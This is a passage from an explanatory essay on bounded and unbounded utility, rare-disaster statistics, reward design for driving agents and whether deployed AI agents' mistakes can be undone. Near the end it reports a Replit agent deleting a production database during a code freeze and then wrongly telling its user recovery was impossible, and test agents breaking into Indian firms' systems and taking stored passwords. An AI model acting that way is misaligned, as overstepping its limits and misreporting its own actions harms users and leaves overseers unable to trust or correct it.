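Going from 99,000 deaths to 999,000 lowers utility by 0.009, about as much as the first nine deaths do. Suppose 99,000 people will certainly die unless the agent takes a gamble with a 2% chance of saving everyone and a 98% chance of killing about 100 million people. The gamble's expected utility is about −0.98, which is better than the −0.99 from refusing, so the agent takes it even though the expected number of deaths rises from 99,000 to about 98 million.

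Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of attitude *negative timidity* and find it especially implausible. They also doubt that the badness of suffering has a limit, since another year of a bad life does not seem any less bad because many bad years came before it.

A floor also makes the weight an agent gives to one harm depend on other harms it can't influence. An accident that kills ten people lowers utility by 0.0099 if nothing else has gone wrong. If 99,000 people have already died on another continent, the same accident lowers utility by about 0.000001, a ten-thousandth as much.

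Uncertainty also distorts the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that a disaster is about to kill 99,000 people. It can either save 1,000 of them or take a precaution that saves ten people only if there is no disaster. It chooses the precaution because the expected value is 0.02 × 0.0099, or about 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 for saving the thousand. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example about a utopia near the ceiling, whose inhabitants would choose a small benefit in an unlikely, worse world over a larger benefit in the world they almost certainly live in.

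The bounded rewards of learning theory are less troublesome in one respect, because they limit each step separately. A robot with a terrible record still has as much to lose tomorrow as it had on its first day. But the distortion still occurs within a single step, because a robot that has already reached the lowest reward has no reason to avoid injuring a second pedestrian.

### Timidity and recklessness

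Unbounded utility also has counterintuitive consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Each further swap again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living past the night is less than one in 10^21.

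Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive positions:

- *Timidity*: the theory sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- *Recklessness*: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

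If a theory is not timid, it ranks each ticket in some such series above the one before it. By transitivity, it also ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. Expected utility theory is timid if utility has a ceiling. Without a ceiling it is reckless, because for any sure payoff x and any chance p, however small, there is a payoff y with u(y) greater than u(x)/p, and a chance p of y is then better than x.

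One response to unbounded losses is to ignore very small probabilities. The Comte de Buffon suggested in 1777 that a rational person could disregard anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 disregards his chance of dying within a day. This is dangerous for repeated decisions because the ignored risks add up. A robot that disregards a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on every trip has a 63% chance of at least one crash in a million trips. Nicholas Smith's modern version lets the threshold vary with the decision to avoid this. But Beckstead and Thomas object that, near any threshold, a tiny change in probability matters more than any difference in value.

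Other philosophers think recklessness is the least bad position. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defends nearly the same view under the name *fanaticism*. It argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either rank structurally identical choices inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Harris's *Summary* of the paper explains the first problem with the principle that doubling all the good and bad effects of a choice should not change which option is better. Bounded utility violates this principle because the extra value shrinks as the total approaches the limit. Shrinking value may be reasonable for ice cream, but saving a life isn't worth less because someone has already saved four others.

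Wilkinson also argues that non-fanatics may have to consider what happened in ancient Egypt, since the value of past lives affects how close the world is to the ceiling. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) agrees that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be defended in full generality. But according to a summary of the paper, he allows that an agent with incomplete preferences could be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

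Recklessness can also make a St. Petersburg gamble better than every prize it can pay, so a player who has just won would always give up the prize for another game. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories face some version of this problem unless they reject the very plausible principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

The corresponding view for losses is *negative recklessness*, in which an agent accepts any sure loss to avoid even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Suppose each delivery trip earns 90 points but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^15 points. The expected loss from that risk is 1,000 points, so the robot stays in the depot. Many people would call that prudent, but the view causes trouble when staying in the depot also carries a risk.

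### Paralysis

Suppose the robot thinks that going out has a 10% chance of an infinite loss and staying in has a chance of one in 10^20. The expected utilities are

going out: 0.1 × (−∞) + … = −∞

staying in: 10^(−20) × (−∞) + … = −∞

Expected utility can't rank the two options, because both totals are −∞ and the difference between them is undefined. The same problem arises when every possible loss is finite but the expected loss is infinite.

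Liaw and Plaut avoid this by assuming that abstaining always gives a reward of exactly 0. A real default action may be less safe. If the robot is carrying insulin, staying in the depot could kill somebody. De Blanc's theorem extends the problem to every policy of a universal agent whose utility has no lower bound.

The obvious repair, choosing whichever option has the lower probability of infinite loss, means that finite considerations count only when those probabilities are exactly equal. Beckstead and Thomas call the corresponding attitude to gains *generalised infinity obsession*. A robot following this rule would accept any number of ordinary injuries to reduce the chance of an infinite loss by one in 10^30. It would also need to estimate that difference, which nobody knows how to do.

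A better repair is Mark Colyvan's *relative expected utility*, which takes the difference in utility between two options in each possible state of the world, then averages those differences. If an asteroid might destroy the city whichever road the robot takes, the difference in that state is zero, so the asteroid doesn't affect the decision. Colyvan uses the example of the Petrograd game, which always pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game. Both have infinite expected utility, but the average difference between them is 1. The method fails when the options lead to infinite losses in different states, because the average then contains both ∞ and −∞. For example, it can't settle whether the robot should make a delivery if making the trip and failing to deliver could each cause an infinite loss.

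Expected utility can also be undefined for a single option if both gains and losses are unbounded. In the Pasadena game, the player flips a coin until it first lands heads, on flip n. The player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses 2^n/n if n is even. The terms of the expected utility are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which add up to about 0.69 in that order. Repeatedly taking one positive term and then two negative ones gives half as much, and other orders can give any number. The rules give no reason to prefer one order over another.

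### Why limit gains but not losses?

A ceiling on gains prevents the ambiguity of the Pasadena game. The positive terms then have a finite total, so the sum is the same in any order, whether it is finite or −∞. The table compares the four combinations for an agent that maximises expected utility.

| Limits on utility | Expected utility of an option | Behaviour at extreme stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finite, infinite or undefined | Gambles on tiny chances of huge gains; accepts any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a huge one |
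| Ceiling only | Finite or −∞ | Accepts any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a huge one; barely values gains near the ceiling |
| Floor only | Finite or +∞ | Gambles on tiny chances of huge gains; barely minds making a disaster worse |
| Both | Always finite | Barely values gains near the ceiling; barely minds making a disaster worse |

Liaw and Plaut's model puts an upper bound on rewards but no lower bound. This suits a delivery robot, because the upper bound discourages it from risking harm for the chance of an exceptionally good delivery.

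The asymmetry comes from the task, however, not from a general truth about value. Beckstead and Thomas think a ceiling on the value of good lives is implausible too, although they are more sceptical of a floor. The asymmetry also depends on which outcome counts as zero. If an ambulance robot gets 0 for staying parked while a patient dies, then saving the patient should earn as much as a fatal accident loses. A model in which acting can never gain more than 1 would keep that robot parked far too often.

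### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman applied similar reasoning to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). He argued that uncertainty about the climate and the damage it could do makes extreme losses much more important than they are in standard cost-benefit analysis. His result is known as the *dismal theorem*.

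A simplified version needs a utility function that is bounded above but not below. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let utility be −1/C, a standard form in economics. Utility is then −1 at today's consumption, −2 at half of it, and −1,000 at a thousandth of it.

Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a known standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 1/C is e^(0.1²/2), or about 1.005, so the uncertainty makes little difference.

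In reality nobody knows the standard deviation, and economists have to estimate it from limited data. Averaging over its possible values gives the forecast heavier tails. With a standard prior and n observations, the probability density of a fall to C = e^(−k) shrinks like 1/k^n for large k. The badness of that outcome is e^k. The expected loss therefore adds up terms proportional to

e^k / k^n

which grow without limit as k increases, so the total is infinite. More data only increases n, and an exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power. Weitzman stresses that the heavy tails remain after Bayesian learning.

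Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In the simplified version, the average of 1/C is infinite only if the tail is heavy enough and the utility function has no floor. If the tail stays normal, the average is 1.005. If consumption can't fall below some positive level, the average is finite even with heavy tails.

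The next table shows how much that level matters. It uses four observations, which give a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and an estimated spread of 0.1. The last column uses a utility of −1/C², which represents a stronger aversion to disaster.

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Average of 1/C | Average of 1/C² |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.017 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 1.021 | 5.5 |
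| 0.0001% | 1.57 | About 470,000 |
| No lower limit | Infinite | Infinite |

The middle column supports Nordhaus. The lower limit hardly matters until consumption falls well below a thousandth of today's level, by which point most people would have starved. The infinite loss comes from applying a utility formula to conditions it no longer describes.

The last column supports Weitzman, because lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% more than quadruples the answer, and economists cannot determine the right limit from any data. Nordhaus concedes that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions.

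Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Later, in a symposium that also included Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. This is the stronger position. The theorem shows that a finite estimate can depend mainly on an assumption about the tail that nobody can check. It doesn't justify spending everything on preventing climate change, since the same argument would apply to any other danger with a heavy enough tail.

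### Two meanings of "unbounded"

Mathematical models often include impossible values for convenience. For example, a normal distribution of adult heights assigns some probability to heights below zero, but nobody concludes that such heights are possible.

Calling losses "unbounded" in a model can mean two things. It can be a claim about the world, that for every possible harm there is a worse one, which is hard to defend for a delivery robot. It can also mean that the designer refuses to fix a limit in advance, so any guarantee must hold whatever the limit turns out to be. This requirement is reasonable when nobody has seen the system's worst failures.

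UCB1 doesn't meet the requirement, because its user has to know the reward range in advance. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does, because its regret bound doesn't depend on the largest possible loss, whether that is a thousand points or 10^100.

Under the second reading, infinite expected regret for the careless first commit with Cauchy inputs means only that no single finite number bounds expected regret for every possible floor. Any guarantee for careless exploration must therefore depend on the size of the worst loss, which is often what a designer knows least about.

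## Is a very large finite bound good enough?

Suppose a designer picks a finite bound on losses, large enough to cover any plausible disaster, and applies the standard theory. This works surprisingly well for one careless commit with Cauchy inputs, since a floor at minus one million cuts expected regret from infinity to about 8.7. It works much less well for an algorithm like UCB1, which uses the reward range to decide how much to explore.

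### A range of a million

Let the delivery robot choose between two roads whose average rewards differ by 1 point, and set B to 1,000,000 to allow for a fatal accident. By UCB1's guarantee, the worse road adds at most about 8 · B² · ln T / gap to regret over T trips. A robot that always took the worse road would have a regret of gap · T, so the guarantee is informative only when

8 · B² · ln T / gap < gap · T

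With B = 10^6 and a gap of 1, this becomes

T > 8 × 10^12 · ln T

At this size ln T is about 33, so T has to exceed 2.7 × 10^14. A robot making one trip every second would take 8.4 million years to make that many trips.

A tighter proof would not help much, because UCB1 really does explore this much. After a million trips, split about evenly, each road's uncertainty bonus is about 7,400 points, so a 1-point difference in the averages hardly affects the choice. If every average matched the true mean, UCB1 would have taken the better road 500,067 times and the worse one 499,933 times. After a billion trips, it would still be taking the worse road 49.8% of the time.

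### Bernstein's inequality to the rescue

Defenders of bounded rewards have a good reply, which is that UCB1 is the wrong algorithm for this problem. Nearly all of the robot's rewards lie within a few points of each other, and an algorithm built on Bernstein's inequality can take advantage of that. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009) proved that with their version, UCB-V, each worse action adds at most about

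10 · (variance/gap + 2B) · ln T

to regret. B² has gone, and B now appears only in a term of its own.

Suppose everyday rewards have a variance of 1, and each trip also has a one in 100 million chance of a disaster that loses the full million points. The disaster adds 10^(−8) × 10^12 = 10,000 to the variance and 0.01 points to the average loss. The bound is then

10 · (10,001 + 2,000,000) · ln T ≈ 20 million · ln T

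which falls below T after about 400 million trips. That is still a lot of trips, but it is about 670,000 times fewer than UCB1 needs. The table repeats the calculation for other ranges, with the same gap and the same chance of disaster.

| Reward range (B) | Trips until UCB1's bound is informative | Trips until UCB-V's bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 million | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 19 billion | 3 million |
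| 1,000,000 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 400 million |
| 100,000,000 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 75 billion |

In the third row, the term 2B is 200 times as large as the variance term, so nearly all of the 400 million trips are due to B. Most of this effect reflects a real shortage of information rather than a limitation of the proof.

The two roads' averages differ by 1 point, so a disaster that loses a million points can reverse their ranking only if its probability differs between them by more than one in a million. If one road has no risk of disaster and the other has a risk of two in a million, the risky road will show no disaster in 50,000 trips 90% of the time, so the two roads usually produce the same data. No algorithm can tell them apart by trial until it has made roughly B/gap trips. Better statistical methods can make the number of trips needed grow with B instead of B², but they can't remove the dependence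 on B.

The designer also still has to supply B. UCB-V estimates the variance from data, and there is a 99% chance that a million trips will include no disaster. The estimate would then be about 1, while the true variance is 10,001. The term in B covers this kind of error only if B is at least as large as the real worst loss.

The reply succeeds by the standard of regret. A disaster that lowers the average score by 0.01 points per trip matters a hundredth as much as choosing the right road, so the robot is right to prioritize the choice of road. But if both roads carry the risk of disaster, the robot will have had about four disasters by the time its guarantee becomes informative.

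### The rule of three

A simple calculation gives the number of trials it takes to rule out a rare disaster. If the probability of disaster is p per trial, and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This drops to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. So n clean trials rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Ruling out a rate above one in 100 million takes about 300 million clean trips.

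The test is also hard to pass. A robot whose true disaster rate is exactly p has only a 5% chance of completing 3/p trips without a disaster. If its rate is p/2, the chance is 22%, and even a robot with a rate of p/10 fails the test about one time in four.

Trial and error is therefore a poor way to learn about rare disasters. If the risk is one in 100 million per trip, a robot that has made 50 million trips has probably never had a disaster, so it has little reason to change its behaviour. A disaster would give it that reason, but could also kill somebody.

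The alternative is to predict the disaster from events that are more common or less harmful. Suppose the robot hits a pedestrian only if its camera misses her (1 in 1,000), its laser sensor also misses her (1 in 1,000) and its emergency brake fails (1 in 100). Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 100 million. Engineers can test each part on a closed track with a dummy. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials without a failure for each sensor and 300 for the brake are enough to support the three figures.

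This reduces the number of trips needed from 300 million to 6,300, but multiplying the figures is correct only if the failures are independent. If fog blinds both sensors together on 1 trip in 10,000, the risk is at least one in a million, a hundred times higher than the estimate, and tests on clear days will not reveal it. The prediction is only as accurate as the model, but a robot without a model can't learn about the accident until it happens.

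### What 300 million driverless miles show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

3 / (1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

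One company, Alphabet's Waymo, has now driven that far. It reported over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the growth as about 50 million miles a quarter. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

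There were deaths over those miles, however. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), two happened when a human driver ran into an empty Waymo from behind, and the third when a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an empty Waymo.

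The result depends heavily on whether these three crashes count. If they don't, 300 million miles rule out a rate above 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, which just passes Kalra and Paddock's test. But that comparison is unfair to human drivers, because the human figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault. If all three crashes count, the estimate is also 1.0 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.9. The fleet could then be anywhere from five times safer than the human average to more than twice as dangerous.

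That comparison makes Waymo look worse in one way and better in another. It counts each death entirely against Waymo, while the human figure spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle involved. But an empty Waymo car has no occupants who could die. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 44 years at 50 million miles a quarter.

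More common harms are far easier to measure. According to El Español, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate amounts to about 180 crashes over 271 million miles, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

These are the company's own figures, though its researchers tried to make the comparison fair by limiting the human data to similar vehicles, surface streets and the same cities, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles and a broader range of crashes, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis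 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

We can reasonably infer from this that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths in ordinary traffic, since fatal crashes mostly begin like other crashes. But here we are predicting rare events from common ones, not applying the rule of three, and we learn little from it about new kinds of failure.

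Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo driverless cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways the following week, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. The company's cars had already driven hundreds of millions of miles, mostly on surface streets, but that record had not ruled out the problem. The incident also casts doubt on the assumption that trials are independent. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, so three cars in one construction zone are closer to one trial than to three.

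Software updates cause a related difficulty, because Waymo's record since 2020 covers many versions and, strictly speaking, each new version starts with no record. Updates usually improve a car, but not always as their designers intended. After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the company updated the whole fleet by November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road safety regulator later opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after it.

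Other fleets have much shorter records. Tesla claims 10 million robotaxi miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether the total includes supervised driving. Even if every mile were unsupervised and free of deaths, the total would rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers.

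### The penalties that designers choose

If a disaster is too rare to learn about by trial, the designer has to decide in advance how bad it is and put that into the reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how researchers had done this in 19 papers that train simulated cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate the relevant scores for nine.

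Their simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher score. This can happen when rewards for progress outweigh the penalty for crashing. For example, a car that earns 50 points for progress and then loses 20 for crashing finishes with 30, while the parked car has 0.

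For a finer test, Knox and colleagues ask how often a car may crash before the reward function favours leaving it parked. Let p be the share of drives that succeed, and find the p at which driving and parking score the same:

score(parked) = p · score(success) + (1 − p) · score(crash)

At this *indifference point* there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash. The drive that ends in the crash covers half the route, so

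km per crash = [ p/(1 − p) + 0.5 ] × length of route

For example, let a parked car score 0, a successful 10 km drive score 10 and a crash score −90. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of success, p, is 0.9, which means nine successes for every crash, or 95 km per crash. Under this reward function, any car that crashes less than once in 95 km therefore scores higher on average than a car that stays parked.

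Knox and colleagues then compared the published reward functions with a very low human standard: drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They estimated these drivers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. All nine reward functions set a lower standard than this. Even under the most risk-averse one, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would be acceptable.

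All nine trained cars in research projects rather than for a taxi service, and one comes from a racing video game, where crashes are harmless. The results are therefore not evidence about Waymo's cars, but they do show that researchers who chose a bound rarely checked what it implied. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

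Keeping the penalty small has a practical purpose. A car that has just started to learn drives very badly, so if a crash loses a realistic number of points, the car learns to stay parked. That is the right decision given how badly it drives, but it stops the car from learning to drive better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

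Suppose a 1 km trip earns 1 point, and the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash. By the formula, the penalty for a crash has to be about a million points, which is in the range that made UCB1's guarantee useless for 2.7 × 10^14 trips. If B is large enough for the car to prefer parking to crashing, it is too large for the theory to give useful guarantees.

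Later practice looks similar. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen works that use the simplest safety reward, a fixed penalty for any collision and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the penalty by hand, and a scrape in a car park loses as many points as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the other rewards. In some designs, a car stuck behind an obstacle loses points for every second it waits, so a long enough wait loses more points than driving into the obstacle.

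Some researchers use better penalties. Abouelazm and colleagues describe some that depend on who or what the car hits, and one that is proportional to velocity² + 0.5. If velocity is in metres per second, a crash at 15 m/s is penalised about 150 times as heavily as one at 1 m/s. They also point out that no industry standard defines safety in a way that designers could turn into a reward function.

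### What a life is worth to a regulator

Regulators have had to assign a monetary value to death for decades. The US Department of Transportation uses a *value of a statistical life* of $13.7 million, in 2024 dollars, to decide whether a safety measure such as a crash barrier is worth its cost. Knox and colleagues propose measuring a self-driving car's rewards in money, which would let a designer use this figure.

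The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, or accept in extra wages for small increases, so nobody has to say what their life is worth. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death.

Economists can defend this bound for a delivery robot because the robot exposes thousands of pedestrians to a tiny risk each. The bound is also far stricter than the published driving rewards. If a delivery earns $10, one death outweighs 1.37 million deliveries, so a million was not an exaggerated value for B.

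The price does not apply to large risks, though. Most people would accept a few hundred dollars to take on an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death, but hardly anyone would accept $13.7 million to die today. Refusing is reasonable, because the money would be of little use to them once they were dead.

A small model shows where the price breaks down. Suppose someone has a lifetime wealth of $3.425 million, being dead has a utility of 0, and being alive with wealth w has a utility of

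u(w) = 1 − 685,000/w

Her utility is 0.8 now and can never reach 1, however rich she becomes. To accept an added risk of death p, she needs a payment c that satisfies

(1 − p) · u(w + c) = u(w)

| Added risk of death | Payment at $13.7 million per life | Payment she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $137 | $137 |
| 1% | $137,000 | $144,000 |
| 10% | $1.37 million | $2.74 million |
| 19% | $2.6 million | $52 million |
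| 20% or more | $2.74 million or more | No amount is enough |

The regulator's price is accurate for small risks, but at a 10% risk it is half of what she needs. From 20% upwards it is meaningless, because even unlimited wealth, with a utility of almost 1, can't make up for the chance of losing it. Every utility function with a ceiling has such a threshold, though its exact value depends on the function.

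This matters for a robot because a risk that is small on average can be large for one person when the robot has to decide. Before the robot leaves the depot, each pedestrian in the city faces a negligible risk. Once its brakes have failed and it must either hit a particular man or drive into a canal with its cargo, his risk is close to 1. Regulators did not intend the $13.7 million figure to settle that choice, but a reward function that used it as the penalty for his death would make the robot hit him to save cargo worth $14 million.

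The price is even harder to apply to extinction. Consider two risks that each give all 8.2 billion people a one in a billion chance of death. In the first, the chances are independent, so about eight people die on average and everyone else survives. In the second, a single event would kill everyone, so there is a one in a billion chance of extinction and otherwise no one dies. Expected deaths are 8.2 in both cases, so both risks are priced at about $112 million. Many people would pay much more to prevent the second, because it threatens all future generations as well as the people now alive. We can't tell whether they are right from the surveys and wage data behind the price, because those data cover only what people give up to reduce risks to themselves.

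Multiplying the price by the whole population gives a finite bound of about $112 quadrillion, or roughly a thousand years of the world's output. Nobody could pay or receive such a sum, and it leaves out future generations. Even without them, the bound is far too large for trial and error. With $10 at stake on each trip, an extinction risk of one in 10^16 would outweigh the gain. Ruling out that risk by the rule of three takes about 3 × 10^16 trips without an extinction, or about four million for every person alive.

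## Can the mistakes of deployed AI systems be undone?

Most of what deployed AI systems do today has far lower stakes than a fatal crash, and somebody can usually reverse it. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's customers use its language model, Claude, to build *agents*, which act by calling *tools*, for example to run a program, edit a file or send a message. Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. By Claude's classifications, only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible (an email sent to a customer, for example). About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval for certain steps, and 73% had a human involved in some way.

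### What the 0.8% means

A small rate per call can be a large rate per job. If every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

Real calls are not independent, though. An agent that answers customers may send an email at every tenth step, while one that summarises documents may never do anything irreversible. Suppose 10% of agents made all the irreversible calls, and 8% of their calls were irreversible. Nearly all of those agents would make at least one within 100 calls, so only about 10% of 100-call jobs would include one. Anthropic can't tell which figure is closer to the truth because it can't reliably link separate calls by its customers' agents to the same job.

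The 0.8% figure is uncertain. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand, although they tested Claude's classifications on internal data where they could. If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate would be 1.6%, and the chance of at least one irreversible call in 100 independent calls would rise from 55% to 80%. The sample covers only one company's customers, in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers keep old versions of almost everything. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long jobs with many small edits. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real work. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported a human in the loop when there was none.

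Irreversible calls are usually harmless. Most emails to customers, for example, are ones the company wanted to send. But a call that changes nothing can still do harm. In one of the groups of calls that Claude rated riskiest, agents retrieve patients' medical records and display them to whoever made the request, and showing a record to the wrong person can't be undone. The share of calls that could do lasting damage may therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

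### Kinds of irreversibility

Some errors are physically irreversible. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber settled with her family within two weeks, which compensated them but could not reverse her death.

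Other errors can be undone at a cost. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The payment left him roughly where a correct answer would have, although it took him more than a year to get it.

Some errors can be undone only if someone notices them in time. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that on 15 October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had broken into the live systems of Indian organisations. In one case, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, the agents obtained passwords that a company had stored in plain text.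 A company can replace an exposed password in minutes, and the exposure does little harm if nobody has misused the password by then. But none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions. The AI developers found them in internal reviews and reported them, and an Indian official said the damage was relatively limited because the warning came in time.

The same intrusions also disclosed personal data and confidential material in business records that the agents read. Changing passwords doesn't reverse this. How much that matters depends on who has the information. If it exists only in a developer's logs and the developer deletes them, the disclosure is almost completely undone. Once the information has reached the public, deleting the original doesn't undo the disclosure.

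Learning theory handles some of these cases better than others. An error that is physically impossible to undo is a trap, and an error that someone can undo with some loss fits a communicating MDP with a finite diameter. An error that someone has to notice in time is like a trap with an exit that closes after a few steps. This is easy to write as an MDP, but a standard MDP assumes that the learner always knows which state it is in. The Indian organisations didn't know they were in trouble, so they could not have used the exit themselves.

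### A database that came back

People can also be wrong about whether they can undo an error. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit that writes and runs programs for its users. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning that the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted the application's production database, which held its live data.

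According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data with a *rollback*, the Replit feature that returns an application to an earlier saved state. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin first wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, and later that "the rollback did work". Fortune instead describes the recovery as manual, but both accounts agree that the data came back. At least on Lemkin's account, then, the agent was wrong to say that recovery was impossible. He suspected that it had either made up its answer or not known about the options.

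The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. According to the documentation, a rollback also discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own. Undoing the deletion within a few hours would therefore have discarded little work, but the loss would have grown each day. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding the database by hand, a rollback at the end of that week would have erased his work.

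Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is the most important change because it lets an agent make mistakes on a copy, where they matter less. Users of other agents may not have a platform that provides these protections, and someone who runs an agent on their own computer can restore an earlier state only if they saved it. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly mentions a case a few days after the Replit incident in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

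Replit's agent thought a reversible deletion was permanent. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that thinks a permanent deletion is reversible has less reason to stop and ask. This is a good argument against letting an agent decide which of its own actions need approval.

### Building recoverability in

Engineers often try to design systems so that the recoverability assumption holds. One way is to run the agent in a *simulator*, an imitation of the world where its actions have no real effects. For software agents, a language model can provide the imitation. In the test system ToolEmu, for example, a model writes the replies that real tools would have given.

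A *sandbox* is a real computer, or part of one, that engineers isolate from everything else. The agent's actions have real effects inside it, and a reset removes them. This gives more realistic results than a simulator, but if the agent escapes, a reset doesn't undo the damage it does outside the sandbox.

*Staged release* limits how many people a mistake can reach before the developer withdraws the system. Suppose a software update makes a fleet of robots cause one serious accident in every 10,000 trips, and the fleet makes 100,000 trips a day. The update would cause about ten accidents on the first day if every robot received it at once, but only one every ten days on average if 1% of the fleet did. The smaller release does far less harm but takes longer to reveal the problem. If the developer waits only a week before releasing the update to everyone, the first stage has about a 50% chance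 of passing without an accident.

Programmers can also pair each action with another that compensates for it. Database engineers have done this since the 1980s under the name *saga*. For example, a program that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a rental car cancels the hotel and then the flight. Cancelling may incur a fee, and the airline will still have a record of the booking, so the program only approximately restores the original situation.

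Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the same idea to agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They distinguish four kinds of action:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, don't change the world.
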